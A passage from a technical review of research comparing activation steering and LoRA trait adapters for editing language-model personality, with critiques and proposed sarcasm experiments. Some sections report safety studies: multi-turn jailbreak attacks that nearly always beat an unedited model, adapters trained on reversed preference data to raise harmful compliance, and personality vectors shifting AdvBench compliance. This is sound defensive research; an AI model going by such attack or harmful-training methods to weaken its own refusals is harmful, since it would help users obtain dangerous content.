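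These benchmarks don't show whether a sarcastic adapter preserves ability, because Maiya and colleagues did not run them on that persona. They also ran no steered models for comparison. The tests score a model on the probabilities it assigns to given answers, so it never has to write anything. A sarcastic model could rank the right answer first on MMLU and still refuse to give it to a user.

Character training changes more than one trait. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a judge guessed which it had chosen. They used 25,000 of these choices to rank about 150 traits. After training with the loving constitution, the average rank correlation between the three models' lists rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Training also suppressed traits opposed to those in the constitution, although the constitutions mostly describe only what the assistant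 should be like. These changes are a success if the goal is a whole character, but someone who only wants to make the assistant more sarcastic would consider many of them unwanted side effects.

### Subtracting opposite fine-tunes

A trait can also be isolated by training two models in opposite directions and subtracting one from the other. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, call this contrastive weight steering. They first tell a model to show a trait, collect its answers to simple questions, and do the same for the opposite trait. They then fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, without the instructions, and calculate

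w = θ₊ − θ₋

Here θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two fine-tuned copies. Adding a multiple of w to the original weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Subtracting θ₋ from θ₊ also cancels any effect of training that the two copies share, as long as that effect simply adds to the trait's effect.

Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with persona vectors on three kinds of task. On sycophancy tests that differed considerably from the training questions, weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of the model's answers. Persona vectors had little effect on content and more on tone. This difference would matter for sarcasm, which needs a change in both tone and stance towards the user.

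For the evil trait, persona vectors carried over less well to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. When the model reasoned before choosing, persona vectors also produced more conflicts between its reasoning and its final answer. The exact question format made a large difference.

The last task was to restore refusals in a model that had learned never to refuse school mathematics questions. Fierro and Roger used a narrow set of extremely harmful requests as examples of what to refuse, then tested the model on harmful questions written like school mathematics. Weight steering restored the refusals, while activation steering based on the same examples did not. Mixing the refusals into the fine-tuning data also worked surprisingly well.

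Weight steering did better on all three kinds of task, and the data for the two methods was much more similar than in Maiya and colleagues' comparison. But Fierro and Roger tested only one kind of activation steering, which computes its vector from averages, whereas weight steering had the advantage of training. They measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which provide little evidence about coherence in free text.

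### Training the steering vector as well

Training explains much of the gap. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a vector and an adapter trained with the same objective performed about equally on Gemma 2 9B, and the vector often did better on Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives each method's combined AxBench score, out of 2.

| How they made the edit | Gemma, vector | Gemma, adapter | Qwen, vector | Qwen, adapter |
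|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.06 | – | 1.00 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| RePS, a preference objective | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.40 |

A test of psychopathic tendencies gave an even clearer result. The unedited models scored 50%, and difference-in-means vectors raised this only to 53% on Gemma and 55% on Qwen. With vectors trained by supervised fine-tuning, both models scored 97%, close to the 100% and 99% they reached with adapters. Comparing adapters only with difference-in-means vectors would have wrongly suggested that changing the weights was essential.

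A steering vector's strength can also vary with the input, as an adapter's effect does. Heyman and Vandeputte compared vectors of fixed and variable strength at a coherence of 80. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference-in-means vector reached an average trait score of 49.8, the best trained fixed vector 89.0 and the best variable vector 99.1. On Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were 74.8, 73.5 and 87.2, in the same order. Most of the improvement on Llama came from training the vector, while on Qwen only varying the strength helped.

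Steering results also depend on how the vectors are trained. Hoppe and colleagues combine several personality vectors by training each new one on a model already steered by the earlier ones. At any given perplexity, this produced higher personality scores than adding separately trained vectors together. The comparison covers only two ways of steering, so it doesn't show how either compares with an adapter.

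### Constitutional Adapters: the same text for both edits

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained adapters and variable-strength vectors on the same text, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the earlier comparisons. They studied safety rather than personality, aiming to make small models follow Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, resist harmful requests and still help with harmless ones.

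Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents, mostly stories in which an AI character behaves as the constitution describes. As a control, it wrote a similar number based on a handbook about careful work, covering subjects such as gardening and home repair but no ethics. Each collection has about 45 million tokens.

The vectors use the rule

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

where v is the direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned numbers that set how much of v to add for each token. If w·h + b is 3, the edit adds 3αv. If it is −2, the edit adds nothing. This is almost a rank-1 adapter, except that the direction can't reverse and the edit switches off below a threshold. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one such vector for each of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5 4B, with about 164,000 parameters in total. Their adapters had rank 4, modified one matrix in each of eight layers and had about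 213,000 parameters.

They also subtracted each edit trained on the control text from the one trained on the constitution text, to remove what the two had in common. The table compares the results with a fixed difference-in-means vector for refusal. The figures are changes in percentage points, and those for the trained edits are averaged over three training runs. Defence is averaged over two attacks that build up to a harmful request over many turns, which succeeded against the unedited model 99.2% and 95.0% of the time.

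| Edit to Qwen3.5 4B | Defence | MMLU | GSM8K | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable vectors | +15.8 | −4.1 | −4.2 | −10.5 | −28.6 |
| Adapter | +14.3 | −6.1 | −2.4 | −24.4 | −17.5 |
| Variable vectors minus control | +29.7 | −2.9 | −4.6 | −7.7 | −13.1 |
| Adapter minus control | +30.1 | −4.2 | −2.2 | −20.8 | −14.3 |
| Fixed refusal vector | +7.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 |

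The two edits with the control subtracted happened to improve defence by almost the same amount, and both made the model refuse about 14 points more of the harmless requests, so their other effects can be compared almost directly. At that strength, the adapter lowered the coding score by 20.8 points, while the vectors lowered it by only 7.7. The other differences are small or uncertain. The GSM8K test, for instance, had only 200 questions.

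The adapter and the vectors were not perfectly matched. Against four single-turn attacks, the adapter improved defence by about 31 points and the vectors by about 23. The edits also acted at different places and in different numbers of layers. Results varied widely between runs. On one of the multi-turn attacks, the vectors improved defence by 3.5 points in one run and by 28.2 in another, so a researcher who trained each edit only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which was better.

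Models steered with vectors trained on the control text lost more points on tool use than those steered with vectors trained on the constitution, so the loss had little to do with the constitution. The loss with the control text was exactly 33.4 points in all three runs, which suggests that the models may have stopped calling tools altogether and scored only on questions that needed no call. On coding, adapters trained on the control text lost 6.6 points and those trained on the constitution lost 24.4, so most of that loss depended on the content.

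Lowet and Kurzeja found that the control edits weakened the model's defences even when inverted, so the benefit of subtracting a control did not come simply from the control being harmful. The simple model, which adds a trait effect to a training effect, is therefore incomplete here too.

Lowet and Kurzeja also varied the strength. On multi-turn attacks, the adapter with the control subtracted balanced defence and helpfulness better than the fixed refusal vector at every strength they tested. The variable vectors defended better than the refusal vector only at their full trained strength or above, where they also refused harmless requests more often. These results favour the adapter, unlike the coding results, which favour the vectors.

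They did not score text coherence, but a few results show it breaking down. With the variable vectors minus control, Llama 3.1 8B produced degenerate answers when acting as an email agent. With the plain constitution vectors, another small model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, kept reasoning about mathematics problems until it ran out of tokens.

The edits lasted better than a system prompt in long contexts. Lowet and Kurzeja put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 history of the horse between the system prompt and the harmful request. The prompt's protection faded until the model did worse than with no prompt, while the refusal vector and the constitution-trained edits kept working. The prompt's effect also faded in the 15-turn openness test. The long-context result does not favour adapters over steering, because both act at every token.

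### Trade-offs between the two methods

Many practical differences depend on whether a vector comes from averages or training. The overhead per token given below was calculated from the size of the edits, not measured.

| | Activation steering | Trait adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training | Lowet and Kurzeja computed a refusal vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Their variable vectors needed as much text as the adapters. Adila and colleagues note that steering often needs a tenth as many parameters or fewer. | Maiya and colleagues used about 14 million tokens per persona. |
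| Cost per token | One addition for each number in the residual stream, at every steered layer. | None after merging into the weights. A separate rank-64 adapter adds about 3% to the multiplications in a 4,096 by 4,096 grid. |
| Tuning and reversal | Maiya and colleagues needed constants from 0.7 to 525 for different models. Raj found that adding and subtracting a refusal vector both reduced refusals in free text. | Training gives a natural strength of 1. Baines and colleagues found that inverting an adapter roughly reversed its effect on frustration. |
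| Typical failure | Bas and Novak found that the trait score peaks and then falls as coherence collapses. | Unwanted effects of training. Lowet and Kurzeja found large losses on coding. |
| Spillover | Bhandari and colleagues found that steering openness changed neuroticism slightly more than openness. | Baines and colleagues found that every adapter also changed other traits. No comparison at equal trait strength found. |
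| Robustness to prompts | Maiya and colleagues found it good on Llama and Gemma but poor on Qwen. | Maiya and colleagues found it best on average across the three models. |

Based on the table, a difference-in-means vector is the better choice for a quick or temporary change, because it needs little data and no training. An adapter is better for a character that has to last. The table does not clearly show which method is better for adding a moderate amount of sarcasm with as little damage as possible.

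### A fair test for sarcasm

A fair test would use the same set of paired sarcastic and sincere answers for every method. The same model should write both answers in each pair, and both should contain the same facts. For the ruined jumper, both would recommend lukewarm water, conditioner and drying flat. Otherwise the edit may make the model leave out the advice or copy another model's style. The questions should include some where sarcasm is inappropriate, since a good edit may need to be weaker there.

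Comparing only one adapter with one vector would not show why the winner won. The researchers should also train intermediate kinds of edit, with the same objective wherever an edit needs training:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector and trained fixed vector | whether training helps |
| Trained fixed vector and variable vector | whether the strength should depend on the input |
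| Variable vector and rank-1 adapter at the same layers | whether it matters that the edit changes the weights |
| Rank-1 adapter and rank-64 adapter | whether sarcasm needs more than one direction |

Kunda and colleagues propose calculating a first-order vector from the adapter. Adding this vector to the comparison would be useful because it copies the adapter's average effect without further training. Each trained edit also needs at least three training runs and a control trained on pairs of sincere answers. A well-written prompt should serve as the reference for how much sarcasm itself reduces coherence.

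The researchers should run each edit at many strengths, from barely noticeable to clearly excessive, and compare the methods' coherence at the same sarcasm score. Suppose an adapter scores 44 for sarcasm and 91 for coherence at a scale of 0.8, and 56 and 87 at a scale of 1. Interpolating between these results gives a coherence of about 89 at a sarcasm score of 50. They can estimate the steering vector's coherence at 50 in the same way. Repeating the comparison at low, medium and high levels of sarcasm would show whether the more coherent method changes with the level. Comparing sarcasm at fixed coherence, as Heyman and Vandeputte do, would show which method can produce more sarcasm for the same loss of coherence. The questions used to tune the strengths should not appear in the final test.

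Researchers should measure coherence in several ways. *Steering at the Source* finds that losses on knowledge and fluency tests don't predict when steered text becomes incoherent. A judge model could score whether each answer is clear and on topic, while a simple program records answers that repeat themselves or never end. Researchers should report how many answers fail badly as well as the average score, because one garbled answer in twenty hardly changes the average. They should score usefulness separately, based on whether the answer contains the facts the user needs. They should also test mathematics, coding and instruction following through written answers, and measure hostility separately, since a model can easily become hostile as it becomes sarcastic.

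Automatic scoring makes a large test practical. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used 1,000 questions for each of its 50 behaviours. But human raters should check a random sample of answers at every strength, without knowing which method produced them. They should rate sarcasm and coherence separately, and the researchers should report how often the raters agree. If judge models score exaggeration as strong sarcasm but people just find it odd, the researchers should correct the sarcasm scale before using it to match the methods.

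If raters choose between two equally sarcastic answers, about 200 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 60-to-40 preference at the usual 5% significance level. Each pair should use a different question, because rating the same two answers several times provides much less information than rating new pairs.

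## Experiments on whether traits can be changed one at a time

Editing a model's sarcasm could also make it hostile, anxious or careless, even if its writing stays fluent. Tests of coherence and knowledge wouldn't detect these changes, and many steering studies don't measure them. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), for example, tunes one Big Five trait at a time and leaves the effects on the other four to future work. Researchers who score the other traits generally find some spillover, but they disagree about how large it is and whether it matters.

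### Removing the overlap between Big Five vectors

Bhandari and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of removing the overlap between trait vectors before steering. They computed Big Five vectors for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 8B, then compared the originals with adjusted versions. Soft orthonormalisation reduces the overlap, while hard orthonormalisation removes it, leaving vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another.

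Different ways of completely removing an overlap between two vectors weaken the traits by different amounts. At a cosine of 0.682, removing the whole overlap from one vector leaves it with 73% of its strength. Turning both vectors by the same angle leaves each with 93%.

In both model families, steering one trait still changed others after hard orthonormalisation, which could also weaken the intended effect. When openness was steered on Llama 3 8B, orthonormalisation reduced the unwanted fall in neuroticism by only 14%. If overlap at the steered layer had caused most of the side effects, removing it should have reduced them much more. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the traits are "slightly coupled", but that seems too weak a description of a side effect of 3 points on a five-point scale.

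### PERSONA's case for independent traits

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic, arguing that personality traits are approximately orthogonal directions that researchers can scale, add and subtract with predictable results.

The study used Anthropic's persona-vector pipeline to compute ten vectors for Qwen2.5 7B, one for each end of each Big Five trait. For example, extraversion has an "outgoing" vector and a "solitary" one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts that elicit or suppress each trait, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the steered answers from 0 to 100.

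To test whether trait vectors could be added and subtracted, the researchers turned a 44-item human personality questionnaire into everyday scenarios. GPT-4.1-mini scored the steered model's responses, so the test didn't rely on the model's description of itself. For most vectors, the trait score rose almost in proportion to the steering coefficient. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

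On PersonalityBench, a separate test of Big Five traits, steering Llama 3 8B scored 9.60 out of 10, against 9.61 for fine-tuning with a rank-8 adapter. These results show that steering can reach the intended traits. They don't show that the other traits stay where they were, which Feng and colleagues tested on only a few combinations:

| Vector added to Qwen2.5 7B | Intended change | Change in another trait |
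|---|---|---|
| Nervous, coefficient 2 | nervous 13.0 to 96.8 | careless 2.8 to 18.2 |
| Nervous, coefficient 1 | nervous 13.0 to 45.6 | inventive 63.3 to 63.1 |
| Inventive, coefficient 1 | inventive 63.3 to 88.4 | nervous 13.0 to 12.8 |
| Compassionate, from −1 to 2, with outgoing held at 1 | agreeableness 85.3 to 98.4 | extraversion 84.2 to 86.1 |

Extraversion hardly moved in the last row, which Feng and colleagues treat as proof of causal independence. But this is one pair of traits, and another of their results suggests that the two vectors interact. On its own, the compassionate vector at −1 lowered the compassion score by 19 points, from 90.8 to 71.8, but it lowered agreeableness by only 5.7 points when the outgoing vector was also active. If the two tests used the same questions, the outgoing vector blocked most of the compassionate vector's effect.

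They also tested whether the side effects of two vectors add up when both are applied. The nervous vector alone raised carelessness by 7.7 points, the inventive vector alone raised it by 0.7, and both together raised it by 8.4, the exact sum. This is a weak test because the inventive vector contributed almost nothing. Combining the nervous and outgoing vectors would be a harder test, since both overlap strongly with the careless vector.

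Some personality vectors also changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. The unedited model complied with 25.3% of those in AdvBench, a safety benchmark. The inventive vector raised this to 29.8%, and the vector for the opposite trait, a preference for routine, lowered it to 20.5%.

Feng and colleagues also built a system that chooses new coefficients for every turn of a conversation. A judge preferred its answers to the unsteered model's in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. MMLU accuracy barely changed, but the system set the coefficients close to zero on those questions, so the result doesn't show that active steering preserves knowledge.

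### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is not really about geometry, because Feng and colleagues report cosines at least as far from zero as those Bhandari's group had reported earlier. The cosines are 0.751 between calm and dependable, 0.635 between outgoing and careless, and −0.714 between calm and careless, so "approximately orthogonal" is a poor description of these trait directions. Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable, which may explain them but doesn't make them smaller.

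The experiments differ more in how they looked for spillover:

| | Bhandari and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models with cross-trait tests | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Vectors | one for each trait | one for each end of each trait |
| Judge and scale | GPT-4o-mini, five points | GPT-4.1-mini, 0 to 100 |
| Main comparison | steering up against steering down | mostly steering up against no steering |
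| Side effects scored | all the other traits | a few selected traits |

The two studies had apparently opposite results on whether steering openness also changes neuroticism. Bhandari and colleagues found that neuroticism was much lower when they steered openness up than when they steered it down. When Feng and colleagues added the inventive vector, the nervous score fell by only 0.2, but it started at 13 and so had little room to fall. Much of the effect in Bhandari's experiment could have come from steering openness down, which leaves neuroticism plenty of room to rise. Feng and colleagues don't report the nervous score for that direction.

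Unsteered models already score near the limit on several traits. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) finds that they score high on agreeableness and openness and low on neuroticism, and attributes this partly to instruction tuning. In Feng's tests, the unsteered model scored 93.5 for dependable and 96.1 for calm. If a vector for another trait also made the model calmer, the test would barely show this side effect because the calm score could hardly rise.

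This problem doesn't account for all the evidence in Feng's favour. Inventiveness started at 63.3, so it could have risen or fallen, but the nervous vector barely changed it. Raising neuroticism therefore probably has little effect on openness in Qwen2.5 7B, even if changing openness affects neuroticism.

The judges may also contribute to the disagreement. Feng and colleagues checked theirs against three human experts on 200 answers, and the correlation averaged 0.91. That is better evidence than most steering studies offer, but the check seems to have covered only the trait each answer was meant to show. A judge could therefore still mark nervous answers as careless or miss real carelessness.

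Finally, the two groups define control differently. Feng and colleagues accept a side effect if it is predictable and less than a fifth of the intended effect, while Bhandari and colleagues count any consistent change in another trait as evidence against independence. A user who wants a slightly anxious character may not mind a 15-point rise in carelessness, but a developer of a medical assistant probably would. Steering each trait in both directions with both sets of vectors, on the same model and at equal trait strength, would show how much of the disagreement is factual.

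### What a cosine can show about behaviour

The cosine between two trait vectors measures how much they overlap at the layer where they were computed. Researchers can use it to tell whether the vectors are largely duplicates and how much of one would remain after removing the overlap, but not to predict how strongly the rest of the model will respond to either vector.

Let v be the sarcasm vector and w the hostility vector. Let g be the gradient of the hostility score, meaning the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises that score fastest. For a small steering strength α,

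change in hostility ≈ α(g·v)

The vector w doesn't appear in this formula. The cosine between v and w predicts the spillover only if g points the same way as w. It may not, because w records how activations differ between hostile and friendly text, while g depends on how later layers use those activations.

A two-dimensional example shows how far the cosine can mislead. Suppose w = (0, 1).

| v | g | Cosine of v and w | Hostility change at α = 1 |
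|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.75, 1) | 0.6 | 0 |

In the top row, steering toward sarcasm raises hostility even though the two vectors are orthogonal, while in the bottom row it doesn't raise hostility even though the vectors overlap heavily. Steering with the hostility vector w raises hostility by 1 in both cases, so testing that vector alone would not reveal the difference.

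Measured side effects can also be larger or smaller than the cosine between two trait vectors predicts. Bhandari and colleagues found large side effects at a cosine of exactly zero. Feng's nervous and careless vectors have a cosine of 0.601, so a nervous coefficient of 2 pushes about 1.2 units along the careless vector, if the two are equally long. Yet this raised carelessness to only 18.2, while the careless vector at a coefficient of 1 raised it to 83.8.

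The gradient also changes with the prompt. This fits with *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), which finds that Big Five directions are useful for detecting personality in a model's activations but that their effect as steering vectors depends strongly on context. Explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering. The directions along which activations varied most didn't work for steering.

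For weak edits, the formula suggests that making v orthogonal to g, rather than to w, would better prevent spillover. This would require estimating g over many prompts. At high strength the approximation fails, so the only way to check for spillover is to measure the other trait.

### What happens when two traits are combined

If traits were independent, a researcher could add the vectors for two traits and get both at full strength. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested this on every pair of 19 generic traits, including sarcasm, in Qwen3 8B.

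They first measured 53 traits one at a time in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Some traits were generic, and others described the behaviour of clinicians, primary-school teachers and AI agents. A trait counted as "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. It counted as "steerable" if the score started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10 points.

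All nine agentic traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Six of the 17 clinician traits, including empathy, were also natural in both, and a psychologist who had not seen the results judged all six desirable. Sarcasm was steerable in both models. Pushing a model further towards a natural trait can have the opposite effect. In gpt-oss-20b, adding the humour vector lowered the humour score by 27 points on average.

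Zeng and colleagues then added two generic vectors at once to layer 20 of Qwen3 8B, each at the maximum coefficient of 2.5. The table groups the 171 pairs by outcome. A trait counts as weakened if its score fell more than 20 points below the highest it reached when its vector was added alone.

| Type of pair | Both stay strong | One stays strong, the other weakens | Both weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
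| Natural and natural | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural and steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Steerable and steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 |

In a third of the pairs of steerable traits, the two traits weakened each other. This never happened in pairs that included a natural trait. Sarcasm, anger and impoliteness were among the traits most prone to this mutual weakening, which occurred, for example, between evil and sarcasm. Conscientiousness combined well with many traits, so an assistant may be able to be both sarcastic and diligent. But when a natural trait clashed with a steerable one, the steerable one weakened, so the assistant could instead end up diligent but not sarcastic.

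There is less evidence for the protective effect of natural traits than the number of pairs suggests, because only three of the 19 generic traits were natural in Qwen3 8B and each of the 51 pairs includes at least one of them. The outcome categories also overlap. A pair in which one trait falls from 90 to 60 and the other from 90 to 20 fits the definitions of both the middle and the last outcome, so the counts depend on how Zeng and colleagues sorted such pairs.

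Collapse may also result more from excessive steering than from conflict between traits. Both vectors were already at maximum strength, and the sum of two orthogonal vectors of equal length is 1.4 times as long as either one. Bas and Novak found that trait scores can fall at high strength even with a single vector. Zeng and colleagues don't report coherence for the pairs, so some of the 40 collapses could be incoherent text.

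The cosines fit this explanation but don't prove it. They averaged 0.24 for pairs that collapsed, 0.13 for pairs in which both traits stayed strong and −0.02 for pairs in which one won. Vectors that point in similar directions have a longer sum, 1.57 times the length of one vector at a cosine of 0.24. But if length were the whole explanation, the lowest cosines should have belonged to the pairs in which both traits stayed strong, not those in which one won. Repeating the test with the total push held at the length of one vector would help separate the two causes.

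### Directions for two traits at once

Adding vectors also assumes that a combination contains nothing beyond its parts, which is doubtful for some characters. For example, affectionate teasing needs both sarcasm and warmth, but a model can't produce it by alternating between cutting remarks and compliments.

In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore extracted directions for combinations of traits directly. They used eight tendencies from Jung's theory of personality, which include exploring possibilities and checking logical consistency but not sarcasm. They acknowledge that the theory is controversial in psychology and treat the tendencies only as convenient labels.

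Zai and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters. Smaller models then played each character and answered a questionnaire, which gave the character eight scores. To get a direction for one tendency, the researchers subtracted the average activations of the ten lowest-scoring characters from those of the ten highest-scoring ones. For a combination of two tendencies, they added the two scores and selected characters by the total.

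They then looked for the weighted sum of the two single directions, u₁ and u₂, that came closest to the joint direction u₁₂:

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

The joint direction has length 1, so the length of the remainder r measures how much of it the sum misses. This length would be 0 for a perfect match and close to 1 for random vectors. The table gives the average over 12 combinations.

| Model | Remainder with the matching tendencies | Remainder with unrelated tendencies |
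|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The directions for single traits therefore capture much of a combination, though not all of it. On Llama, their best sum points about 22 degrees away from the joint direction. Gemma's numbers are lower, but even unrelated tendencies gave a fairly close match there, so its directions probably resemble one another more in general. This means the lower numbers aren't evidence that Gemma's traits combine more neatly.

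Some of the remainder may be noise. Each direction comes from only 20 characters, so two directions for the same combination would also differ if they came from different characters. Zai and colleagues did not measure how much. Noise is unlikely to explain all of the remainder, because the combination of introverted sensing and extraverted intuition had by far the largest one on all three models, from 0.60 to 0.68. The measured remainders may also be too low. A character who scores very high on one tendency is more likely to have a high total, so the single and joint directions may share characters, which would make them look more alike.

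Steering Llama with a joint direction for logical checking and exploring possibilities changed both scores. But Zai and colleagues did not steer with the weighted sum, so it is unclear whether the missing 22 degrees affect behaviour. They also measured steering through the model's questionnaire answers, which the persona-curvature project found to be a poor guide to some traits. Steering lowered the scores more than it raised them, and no score rose more than 10.8 points above the unsteered level.

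### Grouping adapters by what they were trained to do

When Baines and colleagues combined two traits using adapters, each trait stayed near the level it had on its own, but other traits changed less predictably. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) examined whether different training objectives remain separate in the adapter weights. The study covers 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, none for personality traits.

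Paul trained eight adapters to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones, by reversing human preference data. The two groups differed only in their training data. In a principal component analysis of the weight updates, the first component, which captures the most variation, separated the two groups perfectly and was unrelated to how long each adapter had trained. A classifier based on features of the weights also made no errors, but it was tested on very few adapters.

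The grouping may reflect the dataset rather than the objective. Every adapter in these groups used 200 training examples and the same random seed, and adapters within a group differed mainly in training length. The test would have been more convincing if Paul had taught the same objective with several unrelated datasets. For example, Paul could have checked whether an adapter trained on sarcastic product reviews resembles one trained on sarcastic conversations.

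The behavioural results suggest that the objectives were at least partly separate. Models with ordinary fine-tuned adapters complied with 11.2% of harmful requests on average, those trained on reversed harmlessness with 26.6%, and those trained on reversed helpfulness with 15.3%. Training on reversed helpfulness had only a small effect on refusals. Paul did not test helpfulness, so the results don't show whether making the model more harmful also made it less helpful.

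Paul then compared weight space with activation space. Simple classifiers could identify an adapter's objective from the model's activations at every layer, but the directions they used were nearly orthogonal to the main directions of the weight updates, with a cosine of at most about 0.098. Paul attributes this to the many layers of computation between a change in weights and its effect on activations.

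This low cosine is weak evidence that adapters and steering vectors change behaviour in different ways. Paul's adapters modify the query and value matrices, whose outputs are used inside the attention mechanism and have a different coordinate system from the residual stream. The directions could therefore look unrelated even if the two edits had the same effect. A better comparison would run the model with and without the adapter on the same prompts and measure how the residual stream changes.

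Paul also tried to turn activation differences directly into adapters by writing them into the LoRA matrices without training. At every strength tested, the model stopped producing coherent language. A safety classifier labelled the repeated tokens "unsafe", which made the broken models look more willing to help with harmful requests. The weight-based classifier, which had learned to recognise harmful changes from the preference-trained adapters, made the opposite mistake and rated every broken model as healthier than any of those adapters.

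## Interventions at smaller sites or with limits on the edit

Steered text may become incoherent because a strong trait is hard to combine with clear writing, or because an ordinary steering vector is a crude way to produce the trait. A narrower edit can help separate these explanations. If it produces the same trait with less damage, part of the damage came from the method. The best evidence that this happens comes from an experiment on humour that steered only three of a model's attention heads.

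### Collapsed text with normal benchmark scores

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist and unsure of itself). They did not test sarcasm. They computed the steering vectors with Anthropic's method and used GPT-4.1-mini to score trait strength and coherence from 0 to 100.

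In one example, they told Qwen to be funny, asked it how to recycle household items and added increasing amounts of the humour vector:

| Steering coefficient | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

Without steering, the answer made jokes but also told the user to rinse bottles, flatten cardboard and take batteries to a collection point. With steering at 2.5, it was mostly the word "like". The instruction alone had already made the model about as funny as it would get, so steering added at most 3 points of humour while reducing coherence by 33 points. Other personas lost coherence more slowly. In a similar example, the "loser" answer still scored 37.1 for coherence at 2.5.

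For every persona except hallucination, MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of its unsteered level, even at steering strengths where free text was incoherent. Izawa and colleagues also measured the steered text's perplexity under the unsteered model. Perplexity roughly tracked the loss of coherence on Llama, but not on Qwen. One possible reason is that repetitive text is easy to predict even when it is meaningless.

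The MMLU result may partly reflect how the tests generate text. A multiple-choice test can miss a collapse that only develops in longer text, as Raj's results showed. Izawa and colleagues also sampled words in proportion to their probabilities when they generated free text, but always took the most likely word on MMLU. Repeating the free-text test with the most likely word chosen each time would show how much of the collapse depends on random sampling.

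The coherence scores seem sound at the extremes. Three human raters agreed with the judge model in 91.7% of comparisons. But each comparison paired an answer that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30, so the raters only had to tell good text from very bad text.

### How to find the three heads

An attention layer brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel (28 in Qwen2.5 7B). Each head produces a vector, and the layer adds the sum of these vectors to the residual stream.

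Izawa and colleagues first looked for the layer where a persona emerges. They computed persona vectors at the input and output of every attention layer and every MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. In the residual stream, the persona vector's direction changed gradually at first, then sharply after one attention layer, and stayed nearly constant through the remaining layers. The sharp change came at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. When they steered the output of each component in turn, only these attention layers raised the trait score substantially, which supported the finding. The one exception was hallucination in Qwen, for which the best layer was 19.

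They then ranked the heads within that layer. Let c be the persona vector at the attention layer's output and cᵢ the part of it that comes from head i. The head's contribution score is

sᵢ = cᵢ · c

The parts add up to c, so their scores add up to c · c, the squared length of c. If c has length 10, its squared length is 100, so a head that scores 40 accounts for 40% of the vector. In each model, the same three heads scored high for every persona, again except for hallucination in Qwen. Ranking the heads by cosine picked out the same ones, so their high scores were not due only to large outputs.

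Izawa and colleagues tested what the heads do by telling the models to adopt each persona, then ablating the heads by setting their output to zero. In Qwen, trait scores fell sharply when they removed the high-scoring heads from layer 20, then from layers 15 and 19. Removing high-scoring heads from layers 24 and 18 had little effect. Coherence and MMLU accuracy remained stable throughout, and IFEval scores remained stable when the heads in layers 20 and 15 were removed. They conclude that the heads specialise in style and persona.

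Another explanation is that the heads carry the instruction from the system prompt. A prompt can influence later tokens only through attention, so a model without the right heads might answer coherently but without the requested persona. A sarcasm adapter needs no system prompt, so removing the same heads from a model with that adapter would help show whether they produce the style or only transmit the instruction.

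### Steering through the heads

Izawa and colleagues compared five places to steer: the residual stream after the MLP, the residual stream after attention, the whole attention output, the three heads, and the three heads together with the heads that oppose the persona. They varied the steering strength at each place and plotted trait strength against coherence.

They reduced each curve to one number, the average of the best trait scores attainable as the minimum required coherence rises from 80 to the highest level that all the methods can reach. Suppose that level is 90 and a method has three settings, with trait and coherence scores of 20 and 94, 45 and 88, and 60 and 83. The best attainable trait score is 60 when the required coherence is between 80 and 83, 45 when it is between 83 and 88, and 20 when it is between 88 and 90. The average is (3 × 60 + 5 × 45 + 2 × 20)/10, or 44.5.

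The table below gives the scores for humour. Higher is better in every column, including those for removing humour from a model prompted to be funny.

| Where they steered | Qwen, adding | Llama, adding | Qwen, removing | Llama, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 40.7 |
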